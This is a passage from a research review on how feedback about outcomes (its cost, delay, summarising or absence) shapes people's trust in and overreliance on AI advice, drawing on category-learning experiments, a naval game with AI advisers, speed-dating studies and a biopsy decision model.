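| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 | 79 | 55 |
| Overreliance | 41% | 59% | 36% | 44% |
| Average score | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

When people saw the advice with the puzzle, time pressure nearly halved the time they took and raised overreliance by 18 percentage points. Their average score fell by only 0.03, partly because second-best advice still earned half a point. At these speeds, a person would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. With timers, they would earn more points in total (about 22 instead of 12) but also lose about twice as many through imperfect answers. Whether that is better depends on how the harm from a mistake compares with the benefit of handling another case.

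Participants received feedback only during practice, so the study does not show how feedback affects this trade-off. It does show that a higher score with feedback would be hard to interpret without timing data, because people might have learned to use the AI better or might just have slowed down.

### An invented break-even example

Suppose that users study the true answer for 5 seconds after each of 50 training cases, and that this later raises their accuracy by 2 percentage points. The time spent per error avoided is

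(training cases × seconds of feedback) ÷ (later cases × gain in accuracy)

In this invented example, the training adds 250 seconds. Over 100 later cases, it prevents 2 errors, which is 125 added seconds per error prevented. Over 1,000 later cases, it prevents 20 errors, or 12.5 seconds each. The table adds other figures, which are also invented.

| Costs included | Per error avoided, 100 later cases | Per error avoided, 1,000 later cases |
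|---|---|---|
| Studying the results | 125 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Studying the results, and 3 seconds more checking on every later case | 275 seconds | 162.5 seconds |
| Studying the results, and 2 minutes of an expert's time per true answer | 52 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| The same, with 20 users sharing the expert's answers | 275 seconds | 27.5 seconds |

Training takes less time per case as users handle more cases, but extra checking continues for as long as they use the AI. In this example, 3 seconds of extra checking per case adds up to 150 seconds per error avoided, however many cases follow. Feedback could also save time. If it made users a quarter of a second faster on each of 1,000 later cases, they would recover the 250 seconds even without becoming more accurate.

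The 2-point gain is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Researchers would need about 6,000 decisions with feedback and 6,000 without to reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82%, even if every decision were independent. An organisation that expects only 100 later cases could not tell from its own results whether the training had worked. The gain may also disappear if the AI or the cases change.

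### Paying for the true answer

Researchers running laboratory experiments can usually get the true answers without extra work. Ahn and colleagues used an existing dataset that recorded what each couple had decided, and Jones and colleagues wrote questions with known answers. Outside the laboratory, a hospital may need a biopsy to find out whether a tumour is malignant, a company may have to pay specialists to review its cases, and some answers come late or not at all.

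In the example, an expert spends two minutes on each answer, which makes feedback 25 times as expensive as the time users spend studying it. Sharing the answers among many users greatly reduces the cost per user, which is a reason to use a common set of training cases rather than have an expert review every user's daily work. Connolly and Miklausich found in their cue experiments that errors in feedback can make people's judgments worse, so a cheaper review may not save money if it is less accurate.

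In some experiments, people give up money or time to learn the correct answer. In the production-line game by Bansal and colleagues, people earned nothing on a case if they asked for the correct answer. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* mentions researchers who imposed a 30-second delay on anyone who verified a system's advice. If each correct answer in the example took 30 seconds, feedback would take 875 seconds per error avoided over 100 later cases and 87.5 seconds over 1,000.

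## Delayed, summarised and missing feedback

In most experiments on outcome feedback, people saw the correct answer within seconds of deciding. Outside the laboratory, results may arrive months later, as a yearly average, or only for some cases. Jones and colleagues note that people who act on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time to learn whether it was good. They suspect prompt, clear feedback is rarest in the settings where overreliance is most worrying.

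### What a delay adds to the task

Suppose a loan officer approves a loan on an AI's advice and the borrower defaults two years later. To learn from this, the officer has to remember the borrower's file, what the AI recommended and why they agreed. By then they have judged hundreds of other borrowers, and the developers may have changed the AI. A good record would preserve the file and the advice, but people seldom write down their reasons for agreeing.

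The officer also has to work out which choice led to the default. It may have been the approval, the size of the loan, the interest rate or someone's decision to ignore a warning in the second year, and the AI may have advised on all of them. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. It hardly arises when a person makes one decision and sees its result straight away.

### Delays of a few seconds

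Psychologists have studied much shorter delays in category-learning experiments, where people learn to sort images into groups by trial and error. In a rule-based task, people can put the solution into words, such as "wide stripes belong to group A". In an information-integration task, they have to combine two features, such as the width and tilt of the stripes, in a way that is hard to describe.

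Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, found that delaying feedback by only 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds did not affect accuracy in the rule-based task but lowered it in the information-integration task, where people fell back on simple rules that did not fit the task.

The researchers took this as evidence for two learning systems. With the first, a person holds a verbal rule in memory and can test it later. The second gradually links what the person sees to a response, and it needs feedback within a few seconds, while the brain cells involved are still active. If this is right, a user who gets late results could still learn a rule such as "the AI is bad at blurred photographs", but would struggle to learn to recognise kinds of errors they can't describe.

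Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) questioned this explanation in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*. They had 130 students sort striped patterns into four groups and gave feedback after half a second or five seconds, with another striped pattern shown during the wait. The delay again did more harm in the information-integration task, where 16 of 32 students with delayed feedback ended up doing little better than guessing, compared with 4 of 30 with prompt feedback. In the rule-based task, 10 of 34 students with delayed feedback and 4 of 34 with prompt feedback did this poorly, so the delay may have hurt some of those students too.

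The researchers then repeated the experiment with 80 other students and filled the wait with the same cross-hatched pattern every time. The five-second delay no longer had a detectable effect in either task. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the striped patterns had interfered with students' memory of the image they had just sorted. A Chinese study of delay and masking, *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响*, also found that a three-second delay harmed learning when a striped pattern filled it but not when the screen went black.

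Delay can also impair the learning of verbal rules. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009) found in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* that delayed feedback made people worse at rule-based tasks that placed heavy demands on working memory.

What people see while they wait for feedback therefore seems to matter as much as how long they wait. This is discouraging for users of AI advice, who usually work on similar cases while they wait. A radiologist may read dozens of other scans before a biopsy result comes back. However, experiments with five-second delays can't show how much people learn from feedback that arrives a week later, when they may have forgotten the case whatever they did in between.

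### One score for many pieces of advice

The game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* made it difficult to trace a result to particular recommendations or decisions. Its 26 players each commanded a naval force in six battles of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, they decided how many of their five aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI, DefenseAI, recommended a number for defence, and another, OffenseAI, recommended a number for attack. The final score of a battle could therefore reflect up to 14 recommendations, as well as the player's departures from them.

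Players tended to score highest when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. DefenseAI instead recommended sending a group as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, but attack timing affected the score less. A player who followed both and lost would usually have gained most by overruling DefenseAI.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often kept the same defensive strategy but attacked later the next time, against OffenseAI's advice. They were less likely to do this after a good game. The researchers conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. They suggest that players took a loss to mean they had too little defence and held aircraft back, without considering whether they had used their defenders badly.

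Players moved toward more defensive strategies after scores of −4 or lower than after scores of 4 or higher (p = 0.043). The difference was not significant when the researchers included smaller wins and losses.

The researchers inferred blame from players' moves, so the evidence about it is indirect. Players rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but the analysis did not use those ratings. The screen also showed running scores during play, so the feedback was not entirely delayed. No group received a result for each decision, so the experiment can't show that the delay caused the misdirected changes.

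The score was also a poor guide to the quality of the advice. The researchers used well-trained AIs in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where players tended to score higher. A player who judged the AIs by the final score could easily have trusted the poorly trained ones more. The same can happen at work, for example if one AI advises a team on easy cases and a better AI advises another team on hard ones.

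No experiment seems to have directly compared immediate and delayed feedback on AI advice. A useful experiment would show people the same results either after each case or a day later, and give half of the delayed group a record of each case and the advice. Comparing the delayed group's two halves would show how much of any harm from the delay comes from forgetting.

### Results for each case or a summary

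An organisation may give users a summary such as "the AI was right on 16 of your last 20 cases". A user who only wants to know the AI's average accuracy learns as much from this as from 20 separate results, because Bayesian counting gives the same estimate either way.

Summaries might stop some people who overreact to recent errors from abandoning a good AI after one bad result. This is a prediction from the error-correcting rule, not an experimental finding. With a learning rate of 0.2, the rule lowers an estimate of 80% to 64% after one error. In a summary of 20 cases, one error changes the accuracy figure by only 5 percentage points, whenever it occurred.

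The disadvantage of giving users only a total is that they can't see which cases the AI got wrong. Suppose that 5 of 20 cases have blurred photographs. An AI that is right on 14 of the 15 clear cases and 2 of the 5 blurred ones gets the same total, 16, as an AI that is right on 12 clear cases and 4 blurred ones. Users of the first AI should be wary of its advice on blurred photographs, but they can't tell this from the total. Separate totals for clear and blurred cases would solve this problem, but someone would first have to suspect that blur matters.

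In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials and then grouped the right and wrong results. People could still learn a rule-based category-learning task, but not an information-integration one.

Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, repeated and extended this work. After every six images, participants heard a high tone for each right answer and then a low tone for each wrong one, so they could count their mistakes but not match them to images. The table shows accuracy in the last 100 of 600 trials, separately for each experiment.

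| Task | Images | Feedback after every image | Feedback after six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with one feature | Dotted rectangles | 85% | 84% |
| Rule with two features | Dotted rectangles | 76%, 75% | 72%, 72% |
| Rule with two features | Lines | 82% | 74% |
| Information integration | Dotted rectangles | 82%, 84%, 82% | 71%, 70%, 70% |

A total is enough to test a simple rule. Someone who thinks wide rectangles belong to group A can apply that rule to all six images. If the rule is right, nearly all the tones will be high, and if width is irrelevant, about three of the six will be low. Someone who sorts by a general impression learns that two answers were wrong but not how to adjust the impression.

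Rules with two features gave less consistent results. Grouped feedback clearly harmed performance when people sorted lines, but the smaller drops in performance for dotted rectangles were not significant. Edmunds and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. The table probably understates the harm, because it leaves out people who failed to learn. In the experiment with lines, the researchers excluded 17 people with grouped feedback but only three with immediate feedback. Grouped feedback also came later, so these experiments don't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of not knowing which answers were wrong.

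A user of AI advice could test a policy in the same way, such as by rejecting the AI's answers on blurred photographs for a month and comparing that month's total with the previous month's. The comparison would show whether the policy worked, but the user would have to think of the policy some other way. Summaries may add little when users already see individual results, as Castellan's periodic messages added little.

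Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether a summary of an AI's accuracy changes people's reliance on it when they see no individual results. They had 466 people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. After 20 predictions, a screen showed that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Everyone then made ten harder predictions with the same AI advice. People who had seen the higher figure agreed with the AI more often, by 0.39 standard deviations.

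The summary did not include people's own accuracy, but they could guess at it from how often the AI had disagreed with them. For example, if the AI was right on 16 of the 20 cases, a person who agreed with it on 16 cases was right on at least 12. A person who agreed with it on only 10 was right on between 6 and 14. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with the accurate AI may have lost confidence in themselves and followed it more. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it was not significant.

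Such a loss of confidence would have been a mistake in this experiment, because the most common answer was right on 14 of the 20 cases in every group, however often the AI agreed with it. Showing people their own score next to the AI's would have prevented the confusion.

### Results that appear only after action

A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient has cancer, but one who decides against it may not find out for years, if ever. A college doesn't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) built a mathematical model of what people in this position can learn about a machine's advice in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*.

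In the model, the machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and the doctor doesn't know which. For each patient, the doctor makes a judgment, sees the machine's recommendation and combines the two, giving the recommendation more weight the more strongly they believe the machine is better. They order a biopsy if the resulting chance of cancer is high enough, and they update their belief about the machine, by Bayes' rule, only after a biopsy. The doctor always does what seems best for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

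In an example with invented figures, one patient in ten has cancer, and the doctor orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. The doctor correctly judges 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without. The machine correctly judges 90% of each group if it is better than the doctor and 70% if it is worse. When the two disagree, the doctor should follow the machine if they think it is more likely to be better than worse, and otherwise keep their own judgment.

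Suppose the machine is more accurate than the doctor, who follows its advice. Of 1,000 patients, it recommends biopsies for 90 of the 100 with cancer and 90 of the 900 without. A biopsy that finds cancer multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is better by 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3. One that finds no cancer multiplies them by 10 ÷ 30, or one third, because a worse machine would raise three times as many false alarms. One result of each kind multiplies the odds by 3/7. The doctor loses faith in the more accurate machine because they don't count the 810 healthy patients it correctly spared a biopsy.

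Once the belief falls below 50%, the doctor goes back to their own judgment. They order some biopsies that the machine advised against, and the results show that its advice was often right. Each correct recommendation among these patients multiplies the odds by 9/7, and each wrong one multiplies them by 1/3. The machine is right nine times in ten, so the belief tends to recover until the doctor follows the machine again. The table shows one possible cycle.

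| Biopsy | Doctor follows | Result | Belief afterward that the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | Machine | Cancer, as the machine predicted | 66% |
| 2 | Machine | No cancer, a false alarm | 39% |
| 3 | Own judgment | Machine was right | 45% |
| 4 | Own judgment | Machine was right | 52% |

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends if the disease is rare enough. With the accuracy figures in the example, that means a prevalence below about 33%. If the disease is more common, biopsies find cancer often enough for the doctor to become sure, correctly, that the machine is better. (The doctor's threshold for ordering a biopsy would have to be higher in that case, or they would order one whenever either they or the machine suspected cancer.)

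When a disease is common, the opposite problem can occur with a worse machine. In the example, if prevalence is above about 65%, so many of the biopsies the machine recommends find cancer that the doctor may become certain the machine is better. Below that level, the doctor eventually learns that it is worse. Adding some mistrust of the machine to the model changes the points at which the doctor switches, but the same kinds of failure still occur.

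The proofs also suggest a remedy. A doctor who orders biopsies by their own judgment alone, and only records what the machine would have recommended, always learns eventually whether the machine is better. A hospital could therefore run a new system silently for a trial period before letting it influence decisions. This would delay any benefit to patients, and the hospital would still learn nothing about patients whom the doctor did not suspect of having the disease.

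The doctor in the model ignores how often the machine recommends a biopsy, which is useful evidence. In the example, a better machine recommends one for 18% of patients and a worse one for 34%. A doctor who knew these rates could usually tell the two machines apart after about a hundred patients, without doing any biopsies. Real doctors seldom know such rates, but a hospital might be able to estimate them. Missed cancers also tend to be found eventually, although that feedback is late. The model proves that selective results can prevent learning, but not that they usually do so in hospitals.

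### No results at all

People who never see results may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin tested this with 301 people and the same speed-dating task. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases. Depending on the group, the AI gave the most common answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but it was right on 70% of them in every group. Everyone then received the same advice on ten cases that people found harder.

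People followed the AI more on these last ten cases if it had agreed with them more before. When their first answer differed from the AI's, the group with the most earlier agreement switched to the AI's answer more often than the group with the least, by 0.49 standard deviations. The trend was the same for right and wrong advice, so earlier agreement increased overall reliance, with no sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. People also thought the AI was more accurate and more competent when it had agreed with them more.

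Agreement can be a reasonable guide. If a user is right on a share u of two-option cases, the AI is right on a share a, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on this share of cases:

agreement = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate AI on 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, so the better AI agrees more often. A user who is only guessing will agree with any AI about half the time and so learn nothing about its accuracy.

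The method fails badly when the user and the AI make the same mistakes. In Lu and Yin's experiment, the most common answers were wrong on 6 of the first 20 cases, and the AI that always agreed with them repeated all six errors. The AI that agreed on only 8 cases was right on all six cases where the common answers were wrong, but made six other errors. Someone who gave the common answers and took them as correct would have put the accuracy of these AIs at 100% and 40%, when both were right on 14 cases, and would have dismissed the one that could correct their mistakes.

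This may help explain why, without feedback, students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues followed an AI that was never right as readily as one that was always right. Both AIs had agreed with each student exactly half the time. In Lu and Yin's experiment with a summary, earlier agreement no longer clearly affected people's reliance on the AI once they had seen its accuracy.

In a third experiment, Lu and Yin gave 402 people no accuracy figures and varied how confident they felt when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. The main analysis covered only the 308 people who had agreed with the AI on at most 8 of the first 12 cases, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one. Disagreeing with the AI on cases they felt sure about lowered people's reliance on it, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. If they had mostly agreed with it on cases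 they felt unsure about, such disagreements made no significant difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when an AI contradicts something they are confident about.
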